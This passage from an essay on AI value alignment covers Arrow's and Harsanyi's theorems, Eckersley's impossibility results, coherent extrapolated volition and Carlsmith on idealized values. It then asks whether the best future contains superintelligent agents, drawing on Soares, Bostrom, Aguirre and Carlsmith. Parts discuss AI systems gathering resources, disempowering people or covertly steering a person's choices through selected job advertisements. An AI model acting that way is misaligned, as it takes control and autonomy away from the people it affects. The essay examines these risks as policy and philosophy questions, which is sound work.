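Majority voting fails the first condition. We could instead give an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, but this fails the third. Suppose three councillors rank the clinic first, the school second and the bridge third, while two rank the school first, the bridge second and the clinic third. The school wins with seven points to the clinic's six. If those two councillors then move the bridge from second place to last, the clinic gets eight points and wins, even though nobody has changed their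 mind about which of the clinic and the school is better.

Arrow's theorem allows a rule to use only the order of people's preferences. It can't take into account that Ana only slightly prefers the clinic to the school while Ben badly wants the school. In 1955 John Harsanyi, another economist, got a more favourable result by looking at people's preferences between gambles. He assumed that:

- each person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility, by her own utility function;
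- the collective ranking of gambles also follows some utility function;
- if everybody is indifferent between two gambles, so is the collective ranking.

It follows that the collective utility *W* of an outcome *x* is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(x).$$

Here *U<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s utility function and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight it gets. Suppose Ana would be indifferent between getting the school for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of the clinic and a 10% chance of the bridge. If the clinic is worth 1 to her and the bridge 0, the school is worth 0.9. We can score the others in the same way:

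| | Clinic | School | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Ben** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Cleo** | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| **Total with double weight for Cleo** | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

There is no longer a cycle, and with equal weights the school is best. But if Cleo's preferences count double, the bridge is best, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. Cleo's choices don't determine them either, since she would choose the same way if we doubled all her numbers. To set the weights, we have to decide how much a benefit to Cleo matters compared with a benefit to Ana, and that is already a judgement about what is good.

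In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the formula ignores fairness. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally. With equal weights, giving it to the first patient is as good as tossing a coin for it, though most people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that an outcome includes how it came about, so losing a fair toss and never having had a chance can have different values.

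Both theorems also take the group as given. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether it includes children, animals and people who don't exist yet.

### Should a machine have one utility function?

We have already seen that plausible judgements about populations of different sizes can form a cycle. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) concludes from such results that a machine shouldn't use a utility function, or any other complete ranking of outcomes, to make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. He is thinking of systems that allocate doctors' time or assess defendants in criminal cases, as well as more powerful ones. He worries less about Arrow's theorem, partly because a machine might be able to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and more about conflicts between principles that a single person accepts.

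Eckersley wants such machines to be uncertain about what is best. One way to do this is to let them leave some outcomes unranked. In the mere addition paradox, A+ seemed better than A, B seemed better than A+, and A seemed better than B. We can't keep the first two judgements and leave A and B unranked, because if B is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then B is better than A. Eckersley proves that to escape any cycle by leaving outcomes unranked, we must give up at least two of the judgements that form it.

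The other way is to give each possible ranking a probability. A ranking without cycles must violate at least one of the *n* judgements in a cycle. The probabilities of violating each judgement therefore add up to at least 1, which means that

$$\text{the largest of these probabilities} \ge \frac{1}{n}.$$

With three judgements, we can be at most two-thirds sure of each. We reach this limit by giving a probability of one third to each of three rankings: B, A+, A; A+, A, B; and A, B, A+. These have the same pattern as the councillors' rankings, so a machine that always preferred whichever of two outcomes was more likely to be better would have circular preferences, just like the council. One of Eckersley's suggested rules avoids this by having the machine take the action most likely to be best if it has a clear enough lead over the others, and otherwise ask a person.

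People who want to give a machine a single utility function have three replies. They can accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a disputed answer into a machine. They can let the machine learn its ranking from people's choices, but he points out that any complete ranking it learns must still violate one of the judgements. Or they can trade principles off against each other, for example by adding some multiple of average wellbeing to total wellbeing. But a multiple that seemed sensible for today's population might make the average almost irrelevant if the population became much larger.

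A better reply is that a machine can be uncertain and still have a utility function. If it can put several moral theories on a common scale, it can average them according to how likely each is to be right, and the average is itself a utility function. Eckersley's probabilities cover only which outcome is better, not by how much, so they don't provide a common scale, and one may be very hard to find. But his own proposal also has a drawback, since a machine that finds two options incomparable still has to decide what to do. He considers doing nothing, asking for help, choosing at random and doing more research, and admits that none of these is ideal.

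Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents will nearly always try to disempower others if they are certain of an open-ended goal, and that uncertain agents won't unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and the second seems doubtful. An agent that hasn't decided what it wants still has a reason to gather and keep resources, because they will probably be useful whatever it decides.

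### What we would want if we knew more

One response to Fred's mistake about the boxes is to use the preferences people would have if they knew more. Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI, applies this idea to everybody. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and "were more the people we wished we were". It would then act on the wishes they had in common.

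In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. We can predict that if he became that person, he would be horrified by his old wish, so the AI shouldn't count it as part of what Fred wants.

Yudkowsky names three things that make predictions of a person's extrapolated wishes less useful. *Spread* is how unpredictable those wishes are, *muddle* is how much they contradict each other, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. The AI would weigh how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%.

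In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would also be more cautious about encouraging things than about preventing them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That might not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably would be one to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. (Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky moves his rules about influence out of the core of the proposal because he worries that a system that had to compromise on everything could never agree to stop compromising.) If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should ask its programmers or shut down safely rather than guess.

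The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the general view behind such proposals, which is that something is valuable for you if, and because, an idealized version of you would value it. He finds the view attractive but doubts that it can provide a single authoritative standard. There are many ways to idealize a person, they may lead to different values, and we can't choose between them without relying on values we already have.

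One of his examples is an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no false statements or faulty reasoning. If the altruist's ideal self has read everything, it is an egoist. He might say beforehand that the novel would brainwash him, but afterward he would say that it had opened his eyes. On this view, no independent facts about what is valuable for him can settle which description is right, because those facts are supposed to come from his ideal self.

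Giving the ideal self all the facts may not settle the matter. A being that knew everything might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and its wishes might make no sense to us. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself rejecting a world of happy puppies in favour of a vast system of tiny mirrors and flickering light, whose appeal it can't explain to him. Also, if everything you know today doesn't tell you how to weigh loyalty against honesty, knowing the rest may not either.

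If we instead let each person decide how to idealize herself, she may be torn about that too, and her present opinions about reflection could be among her mistakes. For example, she might want to make her beliefs permanent before finding out whether they are true. If we let her ideal self decide, we need to know which ideal self, which is like telling people who disagree about voting systems to settle it by voting under the best one. Nor is it enough for an ideal self to approve of the process that produced it, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

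Carlsmith also considers two replies that are more hopeful. All sensible ways of reflecting may lead to the same conclusions, and if they don't, they may still agree about a lot. For example, hardly any plausible ideal version of an ordinary person would want to torture cats, so we can safely call that a mistake. He suggests treating ideal selves as advisers, whom we can choose to follow or ignore.

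Two ways of reflecting can both lead us to conclude that torturing cats is terrible, but to differ on which outcome is best. That much agreement may be enough to live by, but it doesn't give us a best possible outcome.

### Human values and moral facts

Nate Soares argues that averaging over all possible minds, to avoid favouring any particular set of values, misunderstands what it means to be impartial. He wants the future to be good by *cosmopolitan* values, which include concern for strange and unfamiliar minds. He says that these values, though they are about everybody, are human values, because humans hold them and other species may not.

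Suppose that a powerful alien species is about to wipe out a weaker one. A cosmopolitan would care about the welfare of both, but she wouldn't compromise with the attackers by giving up some of her compassion for the victims. A neutral average of wishes, however, would give the wish to destroy the weaker species the same weight as any other wish. If the average included every mind we could imagine, each wish would be cancelled out by an opposite one.

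Soares thinks that when we call an outcome better, we are using a standard that comes from our own brains, though we may need to reflect for a long time to work out what it is. Moral realists think instead that some outcomes are better than others whatever anybody values, just as 7 is prime whatever anybody thinks. They can agree with Soares that only values in our brains can move us to act. Our beliefs about prime numbers are in our brains too, but it doesn't follow that 7 is prime because of us.

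Realists have more trouble explaining how we could know these moral facts, given that our brains evolved to help us survive and reproduce. Mathematicians can check each other's proofs, but people who disagree about what is valuable often can't agree on how to check who is right. Carlsmith's essay *Subjectivism and moral authority* compares someone who values joy with Clippy, a machine that values making paperclips. Joy is better by her standard and paperclips by Clippy's, and if the realists are wrong, no fact independent of those standards makes either one correct.

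If the realists are right, which outcome is best doesn't depend on anyone's values, but we might not like the answer. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks whether we would accept it if the right thing for a superintelligent AI to do were to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards.

### A second circularity

Both realists and their opponents might define the best outcome as whatever a vastly wiser deliberator would choose. This defines "best" in terms of superintelligence, the reverse of the definition we rejected earlier, but it can also make it seem that the best outcome requires a superintelligent agent by definition.

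But this deliberator is hypothetical. Courts often decide whether somebody was negligent by asking what a reasonable person would have done, and no such person needs to have been there. In the same way, if *D* is the deliberator, we have

$$x \text{ is best} \iff D \text{ would choose } x,$$

which leaves open what would cause *x* to happen. Ordinary people might bring it about without ever learning that *D* would have approved. To get the necessity claim, we would have to add that only something as intelligent as *D* could cause what *D* would choose.

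Perhaps only a real superintelligence could work out what *D* would choose. That would be a good reason to want its advice, but people could still reach the outcome without that advice, or by following it themselves. The sufficiency claim doesn't follow either, because the sand-counting agent is superintelligent but isn't *D* and has no interest in what *D* would choose.

*D* might even choose an outcome that no superintelligent agent produces. Yudkowsky describes coherent extrapolated volition as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what people would want to run next. He says the successor might be a superintelligence, a legislative procedure or a constitution. If *D* would want people to work out their future for themselves, an agent that built an identical-looking future for them would not produce the best outcome, because the history would be different.

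In Yudkowsky's design, the standard and the agent that acts on it are closely connected. He explained in an online discussion that, if the design worked, humanity's volition would itself determine what the AI's code should be, rather than being something an independent agent tries to satisfy from outside. The volition might also replace the AI with something that wasn't an AI of this kind. But a description of how one proposed machine would work doesn't show that the best outcome needs such a machine.

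Calling the deliberator wise also raises a problem. If *D* would choose an outcome because it is best, then it is best already, and *D* is only a reliable guide to that fact. If the outcome is best because *D* would choose it, we have to describe *D* without using the word "best". We can't call *D* "wiser" if being wise includes knowing what is best, because the definition would be circular. We can avoid the circularity by saying that *D* knows more facts and reasons faster, but then we still face Carlsmith's question of why those improvements are the right ones.

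### What would ants want?

A deliberator much wiser than us might choose things that we have no concepts for. Conitzer, a computer scientist, illustrates this with an analogy in which ants have made humans serve their interests. He writes seven short memoirs by these humans, each of whom serves the ants in a different way.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. When a disease strikes, the humans carry on as before, because the ants have no concept of infection and so never wanted anything done about it. In the second, humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they set up enormous farms of them to release next to the colonies and spear.

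In the next three memoirs, the humans face more careful restrictions. They may study disease, but can help only in ways that the ants understand. Many ants die both in the version where the humans can only give them information and in the version where the humans can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop a drug to cure it.

In the sixth, humans can do whatever they like to protect the ants, as long as they never change the anthill. The humans cover Mars with laboratories and expand through the galaxy, while the ants stay at home and don't know that other planets exist. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to live on some of those planets, even in slightly different anthills.

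The last memoir describes something close to coherent extrapolated volition. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would like some ants to travel at nearly the speed of light. Time would pass more slowly for the travellers, so they could watch other colonies develop quickly.

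Conitzer doubts that there is a right answer for the Council to find, because an ant that could understand relativity would have to be a very different creature. The Council might give up and maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be acting more on its own view of what is good for ants than on theirs.

Our big advantage over ants is that we can ask for things we don't understand. A patient can ask her doctor to cure whatever is making her ill. Conitzer considers whether people could eventually understand anything important with language and help from AI, but he isn't confident that they could. He points out that after a century we still have a poor intuitive grasp of quantum physics.

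Asking for something we don't understand works better for means than for ends. A patient can ask for a treatment she doesn't understand because she will know whether she feels well again. But if we ask for the future to go as well as possible in ways we can't imagine, someone else has to decide what "well" means. A wiser mind using its own concepts may judge the future by a standard that isn't ours, but if we use only the concepts we have now, we may settle for an outcome far worse than what is possible.

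### More than one good way to live

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin doubted the assumption we have made so far, that there is one right standard to find. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and later essays, he argued that values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all genuine but can conflict. A judge who shows mercy to a thief may have to give up some justice, and a society that gives the strong complete freedom can't also keep the weak safe. Berlin concluded that a perfect world, with every good thing in it, is impossible even in principle. He also thought the idea of such a world was dangerous, because people who expect to reach perfection may think that no sacrifice is too great.

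The best possible outcome only has to be at least as good as every other feasible outcome, so it doesn't have to be perfect. Someone with one free day can't spend all of it both in the mountains and at a museum, but one of them might still be the better choice. Berlin's objection is more serious if some conflicting values have no common measure. There may then be several maximal outcomes, each with no better alternative, but no optimum. Even so, an outcome with less liberty, equality, justice and mercy than another would still be worse.

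In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick listed a few dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Picasso, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thought not, and proposed a "framework for utopia" in which people could found whatever communities they liked, nobody could force a way of life on others, and anyone could leave. Yudkowsky's guess about a good future is similar in spirit. He would like a small set of background rules that everybody could learn, without a superintelligence optimizing every detail of people's lives.

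One reply is that a world with many different communities is itself a single outcome. Nozick's argument suggests that the best outcome contains a lot of variety, which is compatible with there being a best outcome. He ranks his framework above any world where everybody has to live the same way. That ranking puts freedom of choice above other values, so it isn't neutral. A religious community that thinks children should never hear about other ways of life would have good reason to object to it.

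A framework also can't leave every decision to separate communities. One town can ban cars while the next town holds races, but they share an atmosphere, so they can't each choose the climate they prefer. For decisions like that, people still need a way to combine their rankings, just as Ana, Ben and Cleo do.

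## Would the best future contain superintelligent agents?

Whether to create superintelligent agents is another decision that communities can't each make for themselves, because an agent built in one town could affect everybody else. Such an agent could produce the future without remaining in it, or the other way round, so there are four kinds of good future:

| | Superintelligent agents remain | None remain |
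|---|---|---|
| **A superintelligent agent produces it** | An agent ends disease and war, and people go on living alongside it and others like it | An agent sets up safeguards against plagues and asteroids, then shuts itself down for good |
| **People produce it** | People build a just and peaceful society over several centuries, then create superintelligent minds as neighbours | People build the same society and never create anything much cleverer than themselves |

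The future in which the superintelligent agent withdraws may be hard to keep stable, because somebody could build another. If the safeguards include a machine that enforces a ban, that machine has to outwit everyone who tries to get round it for as long as the future lasts, so it might have to be superintelligent itself. Nate Soares suggests a less drastic arrangement, in which an aligned AI sets up some guardrails and then hands many choices about the future back to people. But if the AI stays on to maintain the guardrails, this future still contains a superintelligent agent, even when the agent has no need to act.

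### Soares's odds

In the 2022 online essay about the long-run future, Soares argues that people need superintelligent AI to have an amazing future, although having it is far from enough. He compares four scenarios:

- People solve every problem involved in aiming superintelligent AI at what they would ideally want.
- People carry on without ever developing advanced AI or radically amplifying their own intelligence. (Soares finds this so unlikely that he imagines we live in a simulation whose operator keeps stopping us.)
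- A randomly chosen alien species, which has aligned its own AI, takes over our part of the universe tomorrow.
- People build superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with what they would ideally want.

His guess is that each scenario is much worse than the one before it. The aligned scenario is almost bound to come first by definition. His estimates for people without superintelligence tell us more. He gives odds of 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 for the first six outcomes below if no aliens interfere, and rounded odds of 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1 if they might. As percentages, these are:

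| Outcome | Meaning | No aliens interfere | Aliens might interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
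| Conscious "meh" | Less good, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | about 0 | about 0 |

Soares calls these numbers off-the-cuff and says he might revise them if he thought for longer.

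Aliens make such a difference because he thinks the odds are four to one that an alien species, or an AI that aliens built, would eventually overpower people who had no superintelligence. We seem to have appeared early in the universe's history, which he treats as weak to moderate evidence that aliens exist, probably more than 100 million light years away. If life hardly ever evolves, we should expect to appear at a random point in that history, but if it evolves easily, expansionist species will soon take most of the resources, and newcomers must appear before then.

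When Soares says that we need superintelligence, he means that we would probably lose a great deal without it. He still gives people a 14% chance of getting close to the best future by themselves.

The loss also looks smaller in his numbers than in his words. He expects a future without superintelligence to be orders of magnitude worse than one with fully aligned superintelligence. But if no aliens interfere, the chance of a strong utopia is by itself worth at least

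$$0.137 \times 0.95 \approx 0.13$$

of the future's potential value, so the loss is no more than about eightfold. If aliens might interfere, the same sum gives about 0.03, and the loss is at most about 35-fold. (Both figures ignore the small chance of a dystopia.)

His 14% is also evidence about what he thinks the best future must contain. If superintelligent minds had to account for more than 5% of the best future's value, people who never created or became such minds would have no chance of a strong utopia. Yet Soares also says limiting human intelligence would close off a huge fraction of the potential value. Perhaps he is leaving room for moderate enhancement, because the scenario excludes only "radical" amplification and he thinks a lot depends on how much amplification is allowed. He also thinks it matters a lot whether people who dislike their society can always leave and start another.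 If they can, he expects people of today's intelligence to achieve much of what a superintelligence would have, but much more slowly.

### Usefulness and company

A superintelligent agent could make the future better through its work, or its existence could be part of what makes the future good. Most of the usual arguments are about its work. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to speed up medicine enormously, leading to cures for all diseases and treatments that restore old people to youthful health. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, however, finds too little reason to think we are close to a superintelligence that could solve major human problems.

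Even if Bostrom is right, a cure keeps working after its inventor is gone. Soares also wants a superintelligence to help us work out what the future should be like, because he thinks the question is too subtle for us to answer well alone. But people could write down its advice and consult the superintelligence again only if they had a new question.

Defence is a better reason for an agent to stay, since an enemy might arrive at any time. However, we might have plenty of warning. Suppose aliens set out from 100 million light years away at 99% of the speed of light. If we could see them leave, we would see it about a million years before they arrived, because

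$$\frac{100}{0.99} - 100 \approx 1.01 \text{ million years.}$$

That should be long enough to build a superintelligence. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's prospects alongside AI, predicts that superintelligent civilisations will reach the limits of technology long before they finish spreading through space. If so, latecomers could probably match the aliens' technology, though they would have lost the chance to settle the galaxies in between. We might also fail to notice the aliens setting out, and we would have much less warning of a threat that began on Earth.

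None of this would be a reason to include superintelligent agents if they had no work to do. They would then be worth including only if their lives or their company were valuable. Soares thinks they would be. He hopes that we will build, become and befriend very different kinds of minds, and he would be glad to meet friendly aliens even if that meant fewer galaxies for us.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined how valuable artificial minds' lives could be in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). A digital mind might run much faster than a brain, need far fewer resources, and have pleasures more intense than any human's, so it could get much more wellbeing than a person from the same resources. If we cared only about total wellbeing, we would have to give such minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of the resources and people get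 0.01%. By the standard of total wellbeing, this is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. It might also be more than 90% as good for people as having everything themselves, because an economy with digital minds could be so rich that 0.01% would be plenty.

This is a case for including minds with a great capacity for happiness, and they needn't be very intelligent. A digital mind with a dog's intelligence would qualify if it could feel enormous joy. To justify including superintelligent minds, we need the further claim that some valuable experiences are open only to more intelligent minds. John Stuart Mill ranked intellectual pleasures above bodily ones because he thought people who had known both preferred the intellectual ones. Superintelligent minds might have far better pleasures than ours, but we can't use Mill's test to check, because it relies on judges who have experienced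 both kinds and nobody has been superintelligent.

Soares isn't sure that a mind running on a computer the size of a star would be more interesting or have more fun than a civilisation of smaller minds using the same energy. He also thinks a superintelligence needn't be conscious. He is about 90% confident that if we built hundreds of them at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious. People who wanted conscious companions wouldn't build them at random, though. Soares thinks we might turn out to value the company of unconscious aliens if they had a fascinating history and were good to talk to.

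### Nothing left to do

In another online discussion, somebody argued that creating superintelligent agents would probably be a kind of existential catastrophe even if they did just what people intended. The term usually means an event that kills everybody or permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. This writer feared that people would become obsolete because other minds would always invent or discover everything first, and that wishing would become pointless if all-powerful agents granted every wish. The writer cared about who makes a discovery as well as whether it gets made.

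The writer would prefer superhuman systems with no will of their own, which could strengthen human thinking while people chose the goals. This would help protect human autonomy, but it might not preserve the joy of discovery. Mathematicians might still lose that joy if anyone could type in an unsolved problem and read the proof a minute later, even if the system had no will of its own.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) addresses this difficulty by imagining a "solved world", in which technology is about as good as it can get and people govern themselves well. Machines could do every job, and they would also make many hobbies pointless. Someone who jogs to stay fit could take a pill instead, and someone who enjoys shopping for clothes would know that a machine could choose better ones. Even parents might wonder whether a machine would raise their children better.

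Bostrom thinks a good deal would be left. People could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves purposes, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. Other purposes would come from ties to particular people. If your friend wants a cake that *you* have baked, a machine can't bake it for you.

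Chess gives some reason to hope that people would still enjoy doing things that machines do better. Computers have been better than the world champion since the late 1990s, and people still love to play. But some purposes depend on a real need. A medical researcher wants to find a cure because people are ill, and we could hardly let patients die so that she could find it herself. If a world without such problems would deprive her of something valuable, the best possible outcome may still include that loss.

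The worry about autonomy is different, because a superintelligent agent could leave us plenty to do and still make all the important decisions. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence could optimize the world without coercing anybody, since non-coercion can be one of its aims. People obey the laws of physics in everything they do, but their decisions are still their own. In the same way, a superintelligence could shape the world and leave weaker minds to make their own choices, live with the results, and disagree with each other.

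The comparison with physics is imperfect because a superintelligent agent, unlike the laws of physics, could arrange our circumstances to influence what we do. Suppose an agent decides which job advertisements Maria sees, knowing exactly which job each selection would lead her to take. Nobody forces her, but she has less control over her life than she thinks. To respect her autonomy, the agent would have to avoid steering her like this, which could be difficult if it could foresee how almost everything it did would affect her. It might have to ignore some of what it knew, perhaps by showing everybody the same advertisements.

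Autonomy also takes resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers it likely that AI systems with only slight concern for humanity would let us live very well on a tiny share of the reachable universe. Nobody would interfere with us, but we would never have enough matter and energy for anyone to become the equal of the AIs in charge.

### Other ways to get the benefits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks we can have most of what people want from AI without giving up control of the future. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A superhuman system with all three would be like a second intelligent species that people couldn't control. It might treat us well, but he says the future would belong to it. He wants governments to cap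 the computing power used to train and run AI, and to hold developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine the three properties. Companies could still make "Tool AI", which might be brilliant at designing drugs but wouldn't combine all three.

Aguirre believes that many risks would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted. A few companies might use obedient AI to take over most of the economy, or a country might go to war to stop a rival from building superintelligence first. These risks are good reasons to be careful about building superintelligence, but they mainly concern how we reach a future with superintelligent agents. Such a future might still be the best one for people who reached it safely.

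Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, gives a more general account of the alternatives. He sets two goals. One is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems that have "gone rogue" end up dominating the planet. The other is to get access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning the good that it could do if it tried and people let it. He then distinguishes three ways of avoiding failure:

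- People *avoid* the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent AI agents.
- They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control, but can't safely make use of the agents' main abilities. They might let the agents do mathematics and nothing else, for instance.
- They *solve* it if they build such agents, keep control, and can safely use those abilities to get the benefits.

People can get the benefits in all three cases, possibly by using something other than superintelligent AI agents. Carlsmith suggests AI systems that aren't agents, agents that are superhuman only at some things, and agents that think very fast but are only slightly better than people. Agents that care only about the short term might also be safer. People could also enhance human minds, and he mentions in passing that they could even enhance animals. He calls staying safe but giving up the benefits "costly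 non-failure", and he would accept it if necessary.

The alternatives may be slower and more expensive, but how much this matters depends on what holds progress up. If a project needs *t* years of thinking at human speed and *w* years of waiting for something else, such as clinical trials, then thinking *s* times as fast reduces the total time to

$$T = w + \frac{t}{s}.$$

Suppose a new drug takes ten years of thinking and nine years of trials. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the total from 19 years to ten. Thinking a thousand times as fast cuts it only to just over nine, so superintelligence adds less than a year's advantage. A mathematical proof needs no trials, so the same change would cut ten years of work to one year or to less than four days. (A superintelligence might also design better trials, or find a proof that no amount of ordinary thinking would reach.)

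Carlsmith asks only for the *main* benefits, so alternatives that get us roughly as much are enough for him. This lower standard makes the alternatives more attractive as policy, but those that meet it might not produce the best possible outcome. On views where only a small share of possible futures are near-best, they might not even come close.

Nor would they necessarily keep people safe for long. Carlsmith points out that nobody has yet lost control of a superintelligence, so humanity already has safety without the benefits, but the threat remains. Among those benefits, he especially values help with the transition to advanced AI, such as advice on making the next systems safe or getting governments to cooperate. Without that help, people might be less able to stop somebody else from building a dangerous agent.

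### Enhanced humans

A future without superintelligent AI could still contain many superintelligent agents, because a superintelligence needn't be artificial. People might instead improve their own minds with drugs, genetic engineering or brain implants, or run detailed copies of human brains on computers. These people would count as superintelligent agents if they improved enough.

Carlsmith classifies accurate copies of human brains as humans, a distinction that one reader of his work thought was unnatural. The reader imagined that humanity carefully kept making itself more intelligent until people were far more capable than anything likely to be built by 2100, with minds that were largely artificial because earlier humans had designed so much of them. Carlsmith answered that if these people never built superintelligent AI, he would still say they had avoided it. That is reasonable when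 the question is whether AI might take control, but the reader's humans should count as superintelligent agents when we ask whether the best future contains any.

Someone asked online for good futures lasting at least a billion years that don't involve creating a friendly superintelligence. In two replies, humans still became more intelligent than they are now. One proposed a "modest superintelligence" made up of a few people who were born extremely intelligent or had amplified their intelligence. They would work out how to set up a stable world government, then gradually increase everyone's intelligence by copying brains onto computers. In the other, people extended their own abilities and became more than human, in a society where nobody had a monopoly on power.

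Enhancement might not need new technology. A reader of Soares's essay suggested that people could raise their intelligence by a few points in each generation. Those gains would add up over a million years if they could continue. But IQ scores only compare people with each other, and on the usual scale fewer than one person in 50 billion would score 200. A gain of thousands of points therefore has no clear meaning, and nobody knows how far a human brain can improve before it no longer resembles a human brain.

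Enhancement also changes the argument about autonomy. The writer who dreaded an all-powerful nanny wanted to become a god instead, so that writer's best future may well include superintelligent agents, provided they are enhanced humans. People who preferred to stay as they were would still have to live among much greater minds, and might feel just as obsolete even though those minds had human ancestors. Enhanced people might be more likely than machines to start out with human values, but those values have not stopped some clever people from becoming tyrants.

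### Later or never

Many people who want to stop the development of superintelligence don't claim that the best future would exclude it. The prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's statement, for example, is conditional. Aguirre allows that we may eventually build more independent systems, which he hopes would be like wise and powerful benefactors. He wants humanity as a whole to decide whether to build them, after learning how to do so safely.

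In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom notes that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also favours a long pause, arguing that there is little reason to hurry if the choice is between a sliver of the universe within ten years and possibly much more of it after 1,000 years of preparation.

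Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the case for much shorter delays. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everybody's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that launching it immediately kills everybody, the launch increases life expectancy when

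$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40, \quad \text{or} \quad x < 97\%.$$

If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%, or to 67% if it would also make life twice as good.

This compares launching with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research makes a launch less dangerous, the best delay is typically a few years at most, unless the danger starts very high and falls slowly. He suggests it may often be best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. In his model, never launching is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing.

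These results depend on what people could achieve without superintelligence. If Aguirre's tools could give everybody 700 years of life, an immediate launch would increase life expectancy only if the risk was below 50%. The results also depend on counting only people alive now. Suppose humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years, and every year matters equally, whoever is alive to enjoy it. A delay of 1,000 years would then lose a millionth of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one in a million and brought no new dangers. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. In his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the paper leaves out other important factors.

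In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's support for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is among the people faster medical progress might save, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Calls to give up superintelligence permanently are rarer. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* magazine that we should relinquish technologies that are too dangerous, including intelligent robots, and limit our pursuit of the knowledge behind them. The writer who thought that even aligned agents would be a catastrophe would presumably oppose ever building them, but welcomed other kinds of superhuman systems. Danger alone is a weak argument for a permanent ban, because later generations may find ways to reduce the danger. Someone who thinks that superintelligent agents would spoil even a safe future has a better argument for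 a ban. But it would also bind future people who might know much more than we do about what such minds are like, and who might want to live among them or become them.
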